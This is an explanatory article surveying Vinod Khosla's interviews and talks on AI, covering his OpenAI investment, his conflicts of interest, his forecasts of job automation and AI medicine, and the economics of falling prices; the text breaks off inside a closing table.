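# Vinod Khosla's podcast interviews and talks on AI

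## Who is Vinod Khosla, and where has he spoken about AI?

Vinod Khosla, born in Pune, India, in 1955, is an Indian-American engineer, company founder and venture capitalist (someone who invests in young private companies in return for a share of them). His firm, Khosla Ventures, was the first venture fund to invest in OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT. Since late 2023 he has argued in many podcasts, conference talks and press interviews that AI will be able to do most jobs, that it will make most goods and services nearly free (a future he calls "abundance"), and that the United States must win the AI race against China. He has little patience with people who worry that AI might escape human control.

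Khosla studied electrical engineering at the Indian Institute of Technology in Delhi, moved to the United States in 1976, and earned a master's degree in biomedical engineering at Carnegie Mellon and an MBA at Stanford. In 1982 he co-founded Sun Microsystems, which sold networked workstations and servers, and he ran it until 1984. Two years later he joined the venture firm Kleiner Perkins, where his most famous investment was in Juniper Networks, a maker of internet routers. In Masters of Scale's *Investing in the age of AI, part 1*, he says that $3 million became $7.5 billion. In 2004 he founded Khosla Ventures, which has backed DoorDash, Instacart, Square and Stripe. He spoke publicly about AI long before ChatGPT. In 2000 he told the New York Times that AI would make people redefine what it means to be human, and in 2012 he published two articles asking whether the world still needed doctors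 and teachers.

### The appearances and the state of the record

| Date | Programme or event | Host or interviewer | Main subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | Interview for Y Combinator, a start-up accelerator | Sam Altman | Founding and backing companies |
| 15 November 2023 | Cerebral Valley AI Summit | Eric Newcomer | The OpenAI bet, AI risk, China, open-source models |
| December 2023 | Fortune Brainstorm AI | Fortune | AI and the economy |
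| 2024 | TED talk | None | Twelve predictions about technology |
| August 2024 (published 22 September) | TIME interview | Astha Rajvanshi | Abundance, regulation, safety research |
| 11 March 2025 (released 2 April) | Moonshots, live at the Abundance Summit | Peter Diamandis | Robots, free expertise, energy, transport |
| Mid-2025 | Uncapped | Jack Altman | Venture investing and AI |
| Mid-2025 | People by WTF | Nikhil Kamath | AI, careers, India |
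| October 2025 | TechCrunch Disrupt | TechCrunch | AI and start-ups |
| Early 2026 | The OpenAI podcast | OpenAI | The AI industry |
| February 2026 | India AI Impact Summit, New Delhi | Conference | AI in India |
| March 2026 | Fortune 500: Titans and Disruptors of Industry | Alyson Shontell | Life in 2040, tax, China, OpenAI |
| 12 May 2026 | Newcomer podcast | Eric Newcomer | The end of jobs, capitalism, Musk and Altman |
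| 4 June 2026 | Sam Harris's podcast, episode 479 | Sam Harris | Job losses, redistribution, China, chips |
| 13 June 2026 | SparX | Mukesh Bansal | OpenAI, medicine, education, India's IT industry |

In July, Lichtenberg (2026) reported in *Elon Musk's vision of a post-money future got mocked* that Khosla said Musk's forecast that money will not matter in 2036 could come true only if politics allowed it.

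Several of the hosts have ties to him or to OpenAI. Sam Altman, who interviewed him for Y Combinator, is OpenAI's chief executive, and the interview appeared in the year the company received Khosla's money. Jack Altman, another of the hosts, is Sam's brother. Diamandis told the Moonshots audience that his own fund, Bold Capital, had invested in some of the same deals as Khosla. The transcripts contain few hard follow-up questions.

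The transcripts vary a good deal in quality. Fortune's editors lightly trimmed the March 2026 conversation for *Billionaire OpenAI investor Vinod Khosla predicts how awesome life could be* (2026), and Rajvanshi (2024) condensed hers for *Why Vinod Khosla Is All In on AI*. Software produced most of the others. In the transcript accompanying Newcomer's *Two Titans on the Future of AI* (2023), Khosla's name is spelled "CoSla" and the physicist Max Tegmark's is "Matt Stegmar". In The Singju Post's *AI Venture Capitalist* (2025), a third-party transcript of the Moonshots session, the famous "move 37" that an AI played against a Go champion appears as "row 37".

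Those slips are harmless, but the SparX transcript has a more serious error. The site that hosts *Vinod Khosla’s Warning for India’s IT Industry* (2026) marks its text as verified, yet the speaker labels swap about ten and a half minutes in. Bansal's question about whether AI scaling might stall appears under Khosla's name, and Khosla's answer appears under the interviewer's. Anyone quoting from the transcript should check the audio.

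Two of the 2026 conversations are even harder to consult. Newcomer's *Vinod Khosla on the End of Jobs and the Future of Capitalism* (2026) is 65 minutes long and has a chapter list but no transcript. Only about 15 minutes of Harris's episode with Khosla, *When Robots Take Over* (2026), are free. For most purposes, the safest evidence is a figure or claim that Khosla repeats in more than one place, and his OpenAI story meets that standard better than most.

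### The $50 million cheque

Khosla decided on the investment in late 2018, and the deal closed in early 2019. He put in $50 million, and said yes when Shontell suggested that the deal valued the whole company at $1 billion. At that valuation, his stake would be about 5%, or 4.8% if the $1 billion excluded his investment. He told SparX that in 40 years he had never written a first cheque above $25 million.

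Khosla also wrote a letter of apology to the firm's limited partners, the investors whose money it manages. He told them that the deal made no sense because OpenAI was a nonprofit with no product plan or business plan. He told Masters of Scale that he was informing them, not asking for permission. He calls it the only such letter in the firm's 20 years. Its contents are known only from his account, since as late as June 2026 he was still saying he should probably tweet it.

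Reid Hoffman, the co-founder of LinkedIn and a partner at the venture firm Greylock, gave some independent support for the mood Khosla describes when he spoke just before him at Cerebral Valley. Hoffman had discussed OpenAI with Greylock but saw no business model and no plan for reaching customers, so he invested his charitable foundation's money instead. He said this made him "technically first money in". Dina (2026), in *Khosla Ventures is raising up to $5.5bn, its biggest ever*, slightly overstates the firm's role by calling it the first investor in OpenAI, since it was the first venture fund to invest.

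Khosla most often justifies these investments by the size of the possible payoff. He did not know whether the breakthroughs would take two years or ten, but he thought the date hardly mattered because the consequences would be enormous whenever they came. At Cerebral Valley he said that a failed bet loses only the stake, while a successful one returns 100 times as much, so an investor could make fifty such bets, lose forty-nine, and still double the money. With that payoff, a bet breaks even on average if it has a one-in-a-hundred chance of working.

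The arithmetic would justify almost any long shot, but he gives two reasons for choosing this one. The first is the team ("clearly a bet on Sam"), and the second is a pattern he had seen before. He says that when he helped to start Juniper in 1996, every large telephone company told him it would never run its public network on the internet's protocol. He looked at the growth curve and ignored them. By 2018 he thought he saw the same kind of curve in AI's progress towards human performance.

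Khosla's other reason for investing was that he wanted another AI effort in the West to compete with China. He told Shontell that Google had good AI, but that Baidu, the Chinese search company, had a facility down the road from Google and was "stealing all their best people by overpaying them". This may well have influenced him in 2018, but he didn't mention it when Newcomer asked about the investment in 2023, or when Rana el Kaliouby asked him on Masters of Scale why he had invested. He emphasizes it in the 2026 telling, where he also argues that the United States and China are at war over technology. People tend to remember their motives as neater than they were, and the payoff argument is more likely to have been his original reason.

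### What he bought

Khosla invested in a for-profit arm controlled by a nonprofit, though he likes to say that he invested in a nonprofit. He could not have invested in the nonprofit itself, because nonprofits have no shares to sell. Jeremy Kahn, Fortune's AI editor, explained the arrangement in the same Masters of Scale episode, from about May 2025. Outside investors in the for-profit arm held "profit participation units" instead of ordinary shares. Each unit entitled its holder to part of any future profits, up to a ceiling.

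At Cerebral Valley, Khosla put the ceiling on his own return at $5 billion on the $50 million, or 100 times the investment. The transcription software garbled the sentence, but the figures are legible. He used the same figure of 100 in his arithmetic about fifty bets. He said he was fine with the limit, and that people get hung up on structure.

The ceiling on Khosla's returns may no longer apply. Kahn described a plan to turn OpenAI's for-profit arm into a public benefit corporation, a company whose directors must weigh a social purpose alongside profit, and to give investors ordinary shares with no upper limit on their gains. Deutscher (2026), in *OpenAI reportedly raises $11B in new funding at $1.25T valuation*, calls the company OpenAI Group PBC, so the conversion has happened. The value of Khosla Ventures' holding depends heavily on how many shares it received for its old units. Khosla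 did not volunteer that number in March, and when Shontell remarked that OpenAI was now worth a few hundred billion dollars, he replied that he would let her do the calculation.

Deutscher reports that in November 2026 investors were investing $11 billion at a valuation of $1.25 trillion. Five per cent of that valuation is $62.5 billion, which is 1,250 times the cheque and more than twelve times the old ceiling.

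The real holding is almost certainly much smaller. Each time a company raises money it issues new shares, which reduces the percentage owned by anyone who does not buy more. OpenAI's *Scaling AI for everyone* (2026) announced $110 billion of new investment on top of a $730 billion valuation. That investment alone would cut a 5% holding to about 4.3%, and it came after seven years of earlier rounds. The exchange of capped units for shares may have reduced the holding further. However, Khosla told SparX that his firm invested more after the first cheque, which would have increased it.

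The holding belongs to his firm's funds, not to him personally. The funds' limited partners normally take most of the profit, and the firm keeps a cut. Forbes put Khosla's entire fortune at $15.6 billion in May 2026, a quarter of what the naive calculation gives for this one investment.

### Musk's exit and Altman's equity

By Khosla's account, Elon Musk created the opening for him to invest in OpenAI. Khosla says Musk, who co-founded the company with Altman and others, had committed a billion dollars and then "reneged" because he wanted to be chief executive and run it as a private fiefdom. Altman had to look for money elsewhere and, Khosla says, there was no other source. Khosla hedges this more than most of his claims, qualifying it with "as far as I can tell", and he was not privy to the battles before his own investment. His account is therefore second-hand, and presumably came in part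 from the people Musk fell out with.

Khosla's account of the $1 billion is oversimplified, though it has some basis. OpenAI's founding announcement in December 2015 described that amount as the joint commitment of a group of backers that included Musk. In March 2024, OpenAI put his actual donations at less than $45 million and released an email in which he had offered to cover whatever the others did not provide.

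By the spring of 2026, lawyers were arguing the same point in court. Musk was suing on the grounds that OpenAI had abandoned its charitable goals and should become a nonprofit again, according to Khaleej Times' *OpenAI co-founder discloses nearly $30 billion stake, financial ties to Altman* (2026). Jury selection began in Oakland, California, on 27 April. Bloomberg Government's *Musk Put on Defensive Over His Financial Commitment to OpenAI* (2026) describes Musk growing visibly irritated on the witness stand two days later, as OpenAI's lawyer pressed him on whether he had backed off his funding commitment. Closing arguments took place on 14 May, according to Bloomberg Government's *Musk, Altman Make Final Pitches to Jury in Battle Over OpenAI* (2026). Khosla's account matches the OpenAI lawyer's argument, and he had a financial interest in the result. A win for Musk could have jeopardised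 OpenAI's planned stock-market listing, according to Fortune's report on the trial (2026).

Khosla told Shontell that Altman has "great values", a claim he knows people will doubt. As proof, he said that Altman took no equity in OpenAI despite many chances. On whether that is still the case, he said, "As far as I know, it's true." Kahn also said in 2025 that Altman held no direct shares, though El Kaliouby added in the same conversation that he did have an indirect stake through Y Combinator.

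Khosla's inference that money is not Altman's incentive is much weaker. Reuters' *OpenAI chief Altman has over $2 billion stake in companies* (2026) reports that a court document showed Altman held more than $2 billion in companies that have done business with OpenAI. Khosla did not mention these holdings, which could let Altman profit from OpenAI's purchases and partnerships even if he owns no part of the company. Altman also faces claims of self-dealing from Musk and state attorneys general.

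### His interest in being right

Khosla has a clear conflict of interest. His firm and its backers stand to make a great deal of money if AI spreads as fast as he predicts and governments leave American laboratories free to build it. OpenAI is the first company listed on the Khosla Ventures home page, but the firm's interest in AI goes well beyond OpenAI. Khosla told the Moonshots audience that his firm was investing in AI doctors, teachers and accountants, and that it ought to do the same for any occupation with more than 100,000 American workers. His job forecasts therefore cover the same kinds of work that his firm is investing in automating. The forecasts also help to raise money. He confirmed a new $3 billion fund on stage at Cerebral Valley, and by July 2026, Dina reports, the firm was in talks to raise up to $5.5 billion. Even his opposition to open-source AI models, which he bases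 on the threat from China, would hold back competitors to the models that OpenAI sells.

Interviewers routinely introduce Khosla as an OpenAI investor, and the biographical note to his tax article, *Refounding America*, discloses the firm's holding.

Asked about his motives, Khosla says he does not need the money; he told Shontell that his first start-up made him enough for life. He also says that at 71 he has a kind of immunity, because he cannot be fired and has no career to protect, and that he feels he owes it to the country to speak up. Some of his positions support this account. He wants to tax capital gains as ordinary income, which would cost people like him a lot, and he attacks the Trump administration while, by his account, many investors are courting it.

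Khosla may not need money, but he still has a stake in the outcome because he owes his limited partners a return. He told Shontell that he disagrees with the administration on most things but agrees with it on AI. His views on China, if sincere, would explain that agreement, so it doesn't show that he is speaking for his firm's benefit. Still, AI is the subject where his firm has the most at stake, and his freedom to speak has not yet led him to say anything about it that would cost the firm money.

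## How many jobs does he expect AI to take over, and by when?

Khosla expects AI to be able to do about 80% of jobs by around 2030, whether or not employers choose to use it. He has also forecast roughly 50% unemployment or underemployment by 2035 if governments left everything to the market. Journalists often conflate the forecast of what work AI could do with the forecast of how many people would lose paid work, and Khosla sometimes does too.

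### Where the 80% comes from

Khosla first applied the 80% figure to doctors. In *Do we Need Doctors or Algorithms?* (2012), he wrote that a computer could make most routine diagnoses at least as well as the median doctor. He thought medicine would need the "top 10 or 20% of doctors" for at least two more decades, to help the software improve, but would eventually not need the average doctor. Liu (2012), a primary care doctor who heard him speak in San Francisco that August, reported the claim more bluntly, as machines being able to replace 80% of doctors. That December, Khosla's *Technology Will Replace 80-Percent of What Doctors Do* applied the number to tasks instead of people, which matters because a doctor who hands 80% of her tasks to a computer may still have a job.

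By March 2023 Khosla was applying the 80% figure to the whole economy. He told Albergotti (2023), in *Vinod Khosla on how AI will ‘free humanity’*, that "80% of all jobs will be capable of being done by an AI" in 25 years, or by about 2048. He didn't repeat the figure when he spoke to Rajvanshi in August 2024, or in his TED talk that year, *12 Predictions For The Future of Technology*, where he said only that most expertise and most labour would be free or nearly free. His 2024 essay *AI: Dystopia or Utopia?* keeps the 25-year horizon but says that "AI can perform 80% of the work in 80% of all jobs". Royle (2024), in *Silicon Valley billionaire Vinod Khosla says AI will handle 80% of work*, quotes a longer version of the essay, which says "80% of 80% of all jobs, maybe more".

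In mid-2025, Khosla gave a much shorter timeline. He said on Uncapped that within five years, whatever the job, "AI will be able to do 80% of it", and then that "80% of all jobs can be done by an AI" (Lutz, 2025, *Silicon Valley investor Vinod Khosla predicts AI will replace 80% of jobs*). On People by WTF he gave three to five years. New India Abroad's *AI could replace 80% of work in most jobs* (2025) prints his key sentence from that interview in two versions, one with "80 percent of 80 percent of all jobs" and the other with "80 percent of all jobs". The 25 years in his essay include 2030, so he has not strictly contradicted himself, but people who heard the 2024 forecast would not have planned for the change to come so soon.

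In March 2026 he told Shontell that by about 2030 "80% of all jobs, so two-thirds of all jobs" would be within AI's ability, according to Fortune's transcript. As it stands, the sentence makes no sense. The likeliest explanation is that he was multiplying the two figures from his essay:

0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64, or a little under two-thirds.

He called that 64% a share of jobs, but it is a share of work. If AI did four-fifths of the work in 80 out of 100 equal jobs and none in the other 20, it would do 64 jobs' worth of work without fully taking over any single job.

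### From capability to lost jobs

The 64% turns into job losses only if employers use the AI, combine the remaining work into fewer jobs, and find no extra demand for what they can now produce cheaply. If they did all of that fully, 16 people could handle what remained of the 80 affected jobs. With the 20 people in unaffected jobs, 36 people would do the work of 100.

Press coverage tends to skip these steps. The headline over Royle's article is accurate, but her first sentence describes AI replacing most jobs. Lutz's article, which Fortune drafted with generative AI, reports Khosla's Uncapped remarks about AI's ability under a headline claiming that AI "will replace 80% of jobs by 2030". In March 2026 Fortune (2026) wrote that technology "could soon replace some 80% of jobs". Lichtenberg (2026), in *OpenAI investor Vinod Khosla believes AI will be able to do 80%*, kept the capability wording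 in the headline, then added "after mass unemployment". Khosla's own wording contributes to this. In the same answer to Shontell, he said that labour makes up $15 trillion of American GDP and that this "will mostly go away", which is a claim about pay rather than ability.

Khosla made his explicit forecast about job displacement in June 2026. He told Harris that if the economy simply did whatever was most efficient, "we'd probably get to 50% unemployment or underemployment by 2035 or so". (Underemployed people have some work, but less than they want or below their skills.) He immediately added that this "obviously cannot happen" without a lot of political pushback. The summary above the transcript leaves out both the condition and underemployment, so it reads as an unconditional prediction of 50% unemployment.

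The condition makes the forecast hard to test, because if unemployment in 2035 is 8%, Khosla can say that politics got in the way. He thinks the most likely outcome is far fewer corporate jobs and tens of millions more people working for themselves. He also told Harris that within about a decade, an American corporation will be failing unless it has quadrupled its revenue per employee, a prediction that is easier to check.

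He is gloomier about India's IT services firms, which sell programming and back-office work to foreign companies. In 2025 he told Kamath that the business "will mostly disappear", then explained that he meant "transform pretty radically", which is a much milder claim. A year later, according to the summary of *Vinod Khosla’s Warning for India’s IT Industry*, he expected the business to be gone rather than transformed, with new opportunities for India in deploying AI around the world.

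### Why he doubts that new jobs will replace the old ones

Khosla told Harris that if an AI is better than the human brain at almost every function, the past is no longer a guide to whether people will find new work. New work has always appeared despite earlier predictions that machines would cause mass unemployment, but Khosla says every earlier machine was a tool. Steam engines and electric motors amplified human muscle, and later inventions amplified the brain, but a person still had to use them. Workers who lost one job could move to something the machines couldn't do. An AI that capable could do the new work too, and retraining would help much less.

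In the 2024 essay, he adds an argument about demand. American doctors earn between $300 billion and $400 billion a year in total. If AI cut the cost of their work by 90%, patients would have to use ten times as much care to keep total spending the same, but people won't break more bones because orthopaedic care is cheap. Similarly, companies won't order ten times as many audits. He concedes that preventive care, mental healthcare and elective procedures could grow a lot, and that nobody has the data to predict where demand will settle in each industry.

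Lichtenberg collects replies from Wall Street, most of them prompted by a gloomy AI scenario from the research firm Citrini. Citadel Securities pointed out that demand for software engineers had risen 11% in a year, and that productivity gains have historically expanded output and raised real incomes. Morgan Stanley expects new roles such as computational geneticists and "vibe coding" product managers. An AI tool at Deutsche Bank's research institute forecast that 92 million jobs would disappear by 2030 and 170 million new ones would appear.

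The software figure is a problem for Khosla's forecast, since AI is unusually good at programming and employers apparently wanted more programmers anyway. But it comes from a period when AI still needed engineers to direct it, and he expects that period to end. Morgan Stanley's new jobs also look like computer work that a sufficiently good AI would do itself. History is strong evidence about machines that do a few things well, but much weaker evidence about one that does nearly everything well. Most of the disagreement is therefore about whether AI will become that capable.

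Even if AI becomes better than people at everything, economists can argue from the principle of comparative advantage that people can still find work, as long as AI's capacity is limited and worth saving for the most valuable tasks. Comparative advantage protects jobs better than it protects wages, though. Khosla thinks an AI doctor will cost about a dollar an hour to run, and few people could live on what they would earn by competing with that.

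He is less certain about his job forecasts than he usually sounds. Fortune (2026) reported that he predicted "massive job dislocation" at a Washington conference in March 2026, but on whether new kinds of jobs would appear, he said, "Maybe, maybe not. I don't know."

### Interns first

Khosla expects professionals to spend some years supervising "AI interns" before employers replace them with software. In his 2025 talks he said each professional would have five interns, but he said four when he spoke to Shontell. He told Rajvanshi in 2024 that this stage would last a decade. By March 2025, in The Singju Post's transcript of Moonshots, he was saying that the interns might mature in three, five or ten years, depending on the field.

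An AI intern in this sense does the job while a person checks its work, whereas a co-pilot, the name Microsoft gave its coding assistant, helps a person who is still doing the job. An accounting firm, for example, can have a senior accountant supervise an AI that closes a client's books, as they would a new graduate, and let the AI do more as confidence in it grows. In medicine the interns would work under a physician's licence, because the law doesn't let an AI diagnose and prescribe alone. Khosla told Masters of Scale in 2025 that his firm had stopped treating co-pilots as the end goal two or three years earlier.

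AI interns need not put anyone out of work. Khosla told Rajvanshi that the average American patient sees a primary care doctor once a year, compared with four or five times in Australia. With AI interns, American doctors could see patients as often as Australian doctors do, without the country having to train several times as many doctors. He expects AI to be harder on jobs in other businesses. He told Masters of Scale that within a year or two, if it hadn't happened already, somebody would start a company that would reach $1 billion in revenue with ten human employees.

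### Doctors

Khosla has made forecasts about medicine for longer than about any other job, and they have become steadily bolder. In 2012 he thought a phone would, within 10 to 15 years, give him a far more accurate opinion than the average physician of the day. In 2016 the investor Marc Andreessen said Khosla believed doctors were going to go away. Khosla objected angrily, according to Fortune's *How virtual doctor visits could rehumanize health care* (2016), and republished a long paper in which technology frees doctors to spend 80% of their time on the human side of medicine. In March 2025 he told the Moonshots audience that doctors would play "a minor role in healthcare". In June 2026 he told SparX that within five years nobody would need a human doctor except for interventional medicine, such as surgery, burns and broken bones.

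As part of his evidence, Khosla described fracturing his wrist, sending the X-ray to ChatGPT, and forwarding its advice to a surgeon, who agreed with all of it. He and the surgeon first met in the operating theatre. But in the same interview he said that ChatGPT gets triage (judging how urgently a patient needs care) wrong 20 to 30% of the time. He says his son's company reduces that error rate to zero by adding safeguards on top of the model. An error rate of zero would be extraordinary for any medical system, and Khosla has invested in the company.

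He made a more careful case in August 2026 in JAMA, the American Medical Association's journal, in a paper written with Ezekiel Emanuel, Abe Baker-Butler and his own son Neal, who runs the virtual primary care company Curai Health. *Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best Medical Care?* argues, in a passage that Medical Economics quotes, that once AI alone is consistently better than doctors alone, it is also better than the two together, because people who step in to correct the AI are likely to make the result worse. This contradicts the usual view that a doctor working with AI will do better than either alone.

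If an AI is right in 95 of 100 cases, a doctor who overrules it can help in only five and can only do harm in the other 95. Supervision therefore helps if doctors can tell which five are wrong, and the authors think they mostly can't. If the authors are right, the intern stage in medicine should end as soon as the AI is reliably better than its supervisor. For now, though, doctors supervise AI assistants at the start-up that Khosla discloses backing in *Medicine Needs to Get Serious About AI*.

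The JAMA forecast is also narrower than the one he gave SparX two months earlier. It covers five cognitive tasks and leaves physical procedures to clinicians, as Epocrates notes. Under that forecast, autonomous AI could be ready for some, maybe many, medical workflows by 2030 (Physicians Practice, 2026).

John Whyte, the American Medical Association's chief executive, said in Axios's *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI* (2026) that physicians have to stay in the loop, and asked who would want an AI to treat their chest pain in an emergency room. That is a fair point about what patients want, but it doesn't address whether keeping physicians in the loop leads to fewer mistakes. In *Insights from Sumant Ranji, MD*, Ranji challenges the prediction itself, arguing that medicine's decades of experience with quality improvement are a reason for caution. Most doctors already use AI, but as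 an assistant. In a March 2026 survey that Chief Healthcare Executive (2026) cites, 81% said they used it at work, for tasks such as writing up conversations with patients and finding research.

### The dates against the evidence

For desk work, his 2030 date looks much more plausible than it did when he first gave it. The Remote Labor Index measures how often AI agents complete real freelance projects at least as well as a human professional. When Mazeika and colleagues introduced it in *Remote Labor Index* (October 2025), the best agent scored 2.5%. Anthropic reported 41.3% in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026).

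That score may understate how much work AI can do, since an agent that completes 80% of a project and botches the rest gets no credit. But the index covers only remote work, and Khosla's 80% includes farm workers and assembly-line workers. AI needs robots to do those jobs, and his date for a billion humanoid robots is 2040. It's hard to see how AI could do 80% of all jobs ten years earlier.

Other forecasters expect a longer wait. In *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026), the Forecasting Research Institute asked when AI would beat 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. Assuming it happens this century, the median expert said 2050 and the median superforecaster (someone with an outstanding forecasting record) said 2047. This is a tougher standard than Khosla's, because AI would miss it by falling short in a single occupation. The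 panel also answered in April and May, before the 41.3% result. Still, their dates are close to the ones Khosla was giving in 2023 and 2024.

Adoption is much further behind. Only a quarter of American businesses use AI, according to Census Bureau figures in Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (December 2026), although the share is above 60% among computing and publishing firms. A business can also count as a user without having changed anyone's job. For unemployment or underemployment to reach 50% by 2035, most of the economy would have to adopt AI and then reorganise around it.

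In March, Fortune (2026) quoted an assessment that AI was not yet visible in the data on employment, productivity or inflation. The same article described one exception. Jack Dorsey had just cut 40% of the staff at Block, the payments company that Khosla backed when it was called Square, and attributed the cuts to AI. One company's layoffs prove little, and a chief executive may prefer to credit AI than admit to hiring too many people. The lack of a visible effect in the data doesn't yet count against Khosla either, since he wrote in 2024 that life might not feel dramatically different for another five years.

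## How does he expect people to live if paid work disappears?

Khosla expects people to need far less money than they do now. If AI and robots do nearly all the work, he argues, most things will become so cheap that even a small income will pay for a better life than most Americans have today. He has made much the same prediction about prices since 2024, but his ideas about where that income should come from have changed several times.

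### Why prices would fall

Khosla's argument starts with the cost of labour. He told Harris that the dollar an hour for an AI doctor is just the price of the computing power, and that a robot might cost $2 an hour. A robot working full-time at that rate would cost about $340 a month, in line with the "few hundred dollars a month" he quoted to Shontell. Employers who switch to AI therefore save most of their wage bill. They have to pass the saving on, because a firm that kept its old prices would lose customers to cheaper rivals. Prices fall, so a household can buy the same things with a smaller income.

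He expects the government to provide some services for free. His June 2026 Financial Times article, online as Kritik Bakis' *We will need a new tax code for the wealth AI creates* (2026), proposes a federal programme of AI doctors, tutors and legal aid for a few dollars per citizen. At a dollar an hour, that would buy each American a few hours of advice. Entrepreneur India's *Vinod Khosla's AI Vision* quotes him promising every Indian a tutor, a lawyer and a doctor for under a dollar a month.

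Free doctors would not make healthcare free, though. American doctors earn $300 billion to $400 billion a year, only about 7% of the roughly $5 trillion the country spends on health. Most of the rest goes to hospitals, nurses, drugs and administrators. Even spending on doctors might not fall. Khosla argues in the summary of his 2024 essay that patients won't use ten times as much care, but in the full version he guesses that they will, which would leave that spending unchanged. Patients would benefit either way, but they would need less income only if spending fell.

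Khosla admits that housing is an exception, and told Shontell it was "the hardest problem". Robots could make building cheaper, but in expensive cities like San Francisco, much of a home's price is the land, and AI can't make more of it. If everything else becomes cheap, families will have more money left to bid against each other for the best locations. Sam Altman's *Moore's Law for Everything* (2021) starts from similar premises and proposes taxing land as well as companies, but Khosla's June article doesn't propose a land tax.

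### Can $10,000 replace $100,000?

In Fortune's transcript, Khosla says that by 2040 an income of $30,000, and maybe even $10,000, will buy much more than $100,000 does today. For $30,000 merely to match today's $100,000, prices have to fall by 70%. For $10,000 to match it, they have to fall by 90%. Over the 14 years from 2026 to 2040, the yearly falls are:

1 − 0.30^(1/14) ≈ 8%

1 − 0.10^(1/14) ≈ 15%

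Khosla's 2024 essay gives a slightly longer timeline. He predicts that in 25 years or more, someone on $40,000 will be able to buy more than someone on $300,000 can now. Over 25 years, that would require prices to fall by just under 8% a year. American consumer prices fell by about 7% a year between 1929 and 1933, the worst years of the Great Depression.

Free labour alone can't make prices fall that far. Khosla's $15 trillion is about half of American GDP, so if all of it disappeared and customers got the whole saving, prices would fall by about half. The other half is mostly profit, interest, rent, taxes and the replacement of worn-out machines and buildings, and much of that would have to go too. Some of it could, because robots would also build the machines, and Khosla expects fusion to make energy nearly free and AI to find more metal ores. But land would still cost money, and owners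 of AI companies would still want a return.

He doesn't explain how falling prices fit with his prediction that AI will create "enormous corporate wealth" for the public to share. Prices fall furthest if competition keeps AI companies' profits thin. Low prices and large corporate wealth could both be partly achieved, with owners taking a bigger share of a smaller total in dollars. But the government can't tax as profit the money that customers save when competition lowers prices.

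### Debts don't fall with prices

A household with an income of $100,000 and a fixed mortgage payment of $2,000 a month spends 24% of its income on the mortgage. By 2040 it might live comfortably on $30,000 in every other respect, but the mortgage would take 80% of that. On $10,000 it couldn't make the payments. A landlord with a mortgage would have similar trouble, because rents can't fall far while the landlord still owes the bank the old amount.

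The federal government would be in the same position as the household. It owes more than $38 trillion, and if dollar incomes fell by 70%, that debt would more than triple relative to the incomes it taxes. Tax revenue would also shrink. If $30,000 were a good income, Khosla's proposed tax-free threshold of $100,000 would exempt almost everybody unless Congress kept lowering the threshold.

The economist Irving Fisher explained in 1933 how this can reinforce itself. Debtors sell what they own to repay their loans, the sales push prices down further, and the remaining debts become even harder to repay. Khosla argues in the 2024 essay that deflation has a bad reputation because it usually comes with falling profits and a stagnant economy, whereas AI would lower prices while people consumed more. Economists recognise that difference. American prices fell for much of the late nineteenth century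 while output grew quickly. But they fell by only 1% or 2% a year, and even that led indebted farmers to form a powerful protest movement. In the essay, Khosla concedes that monetary policy (mainly the central bank's control of interest rates) might work less well, but he doesn't say what should happen to existing mortgages.

A government could avoid most of this by creating money and sending it to households fast enough to keep prices steady. People would have roughly today's dollar incomes and could buy far more with them. Goods would be just as abundant, and debtors would not be ruined. So the falling prices that Khosla emphasizes are probably the least necessary part of his forecast.

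A bigger problem for him is timing, because wages could disappear years before prices fall enough to make up for them. Citrini based its gloomy scenario on that gap, pointing out that "machines spend zero dollars on discretionary goods", as Lichtenberg reports. In the scenario, the stock market falls 38% with unemployment at only 10.2% in 2028. Kent Smetters, who directs the Penn Wharton Budget Model, a group that estimates the effects of government policy, more cheerfully told Fortune that cheap goods have given Americans a much higher standard of living than they had 20 or 30 years ago. But most Americans had wages throughout that period. Khosla expects the 2030s to be "really chaotic", and at a Stanford event he predicted five years of cost cutting before a deflationary decade, according to Lichtenberg.

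### Servitude and muffins

Khosla doesn't think most people will miss their jobs. He calls much of today's work "servitude", and his usual examples are a car worker who mounts tyres eight hours a day for 30 or 40 years and a farm worker who picks lettuce in 100-degree heat. He told Harris that such work was "a new form of slavery to capitalism", though better than having no job. He also questions white-collar work, asking in the 2024 essay whether it is gratifying for an investment banker to spend 16 hours a day on spreadsheets.

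He is right that many people would give up such jobs if they could afford to, but they would still need an income. He also accepts that older workers may struggle to find another purpose. When Shontell asked how people would cope with losing both income and purpose, he said, "You may be out of luck. Your daughter won't be." He thinks that children who grow up without expecting to need a job will adapt, and that adults could spend more time with their children and ageing parents.

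The essay cites the economist John Maynard Keynes, who predicted in 1930 that people would work 15 hours a week within a century. Incomes have grown about as much as Keynes expected, but full-time workers still work about 40 hours a week. People wanted more than their grandparents had, and many wanted more than their neighbours had, which more production can't give everyone. Khosla hopes consumption will matter less as a sign of status. In his June article, he expects people to compete over reputation and skill instead.

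By 2026 Khosla had a more definite idea of what people would do. In the 2024 essay he had only pointed to sites such as Etsy and to new professions such as snowboarding. He now expects 50 million more Americans to be working for themselves by 2035 as "micro-entrepreneurs", selling things that buyers prefer to get from a human. He told Harris that he could buy a coffee mug from China very cheaply, but would prefer one with a maker and a story attached. Others might grow flowers, carve wood, bake muffins or walk dogs, while AI did their accounts, marketing and legal work. His May conversation with Newcomer also has a chapter on the idea.

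About 16 million Americans are self-employed now, so adding 50 million in nine years would quadruple the total. Human-made goods do sell for more, but usually because they are scarce, and they would be much less scarce with 50 million people making them.

### Who would buy the muffins?

Harris asked how an unemployed radiologist or truck driver could afford these bespoke services. Khosla replied that people would earn some income, and the pride of being their own boss, by selling things that others prefer. They would also need less income because doctors, tutors and lawyers would be free. This answer explains how the truck driver might live more cheaply, but not where his customers would get their money.

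Micro-entrepreneurs could partly support each other. A baker can pay a dog walker, who buys flowers from a florist. But all three also have to pay for housing, materials and whatever AI and robots produce, and that money goes to the owners of land and machines. Unless the owners spend it on what the micro-entrepreneurs sell, or the government taxes it and gives it back, the micro-entrepreneurs will have less and less to spend.

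Harris then pressed Khosla on how the country would get through the early years, when most of the wealth would go to AI's investors, "such as yourself". The free version of the episode ends just as Khosla begins to answer. According to Harris's show notes, the rest covers a "trillion-dollar policy framework to redistribute AI's gains", presumably close to the plan Khosla published in the Financial Times about ten days later.

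### From basic income to a new tax code

| Date | Who would pay | Who would benefit |
|---|---|---|
| September 2024 (essay) | Faster growth would fill "transition funds" | Everyone, perhaps through a universal basic income |
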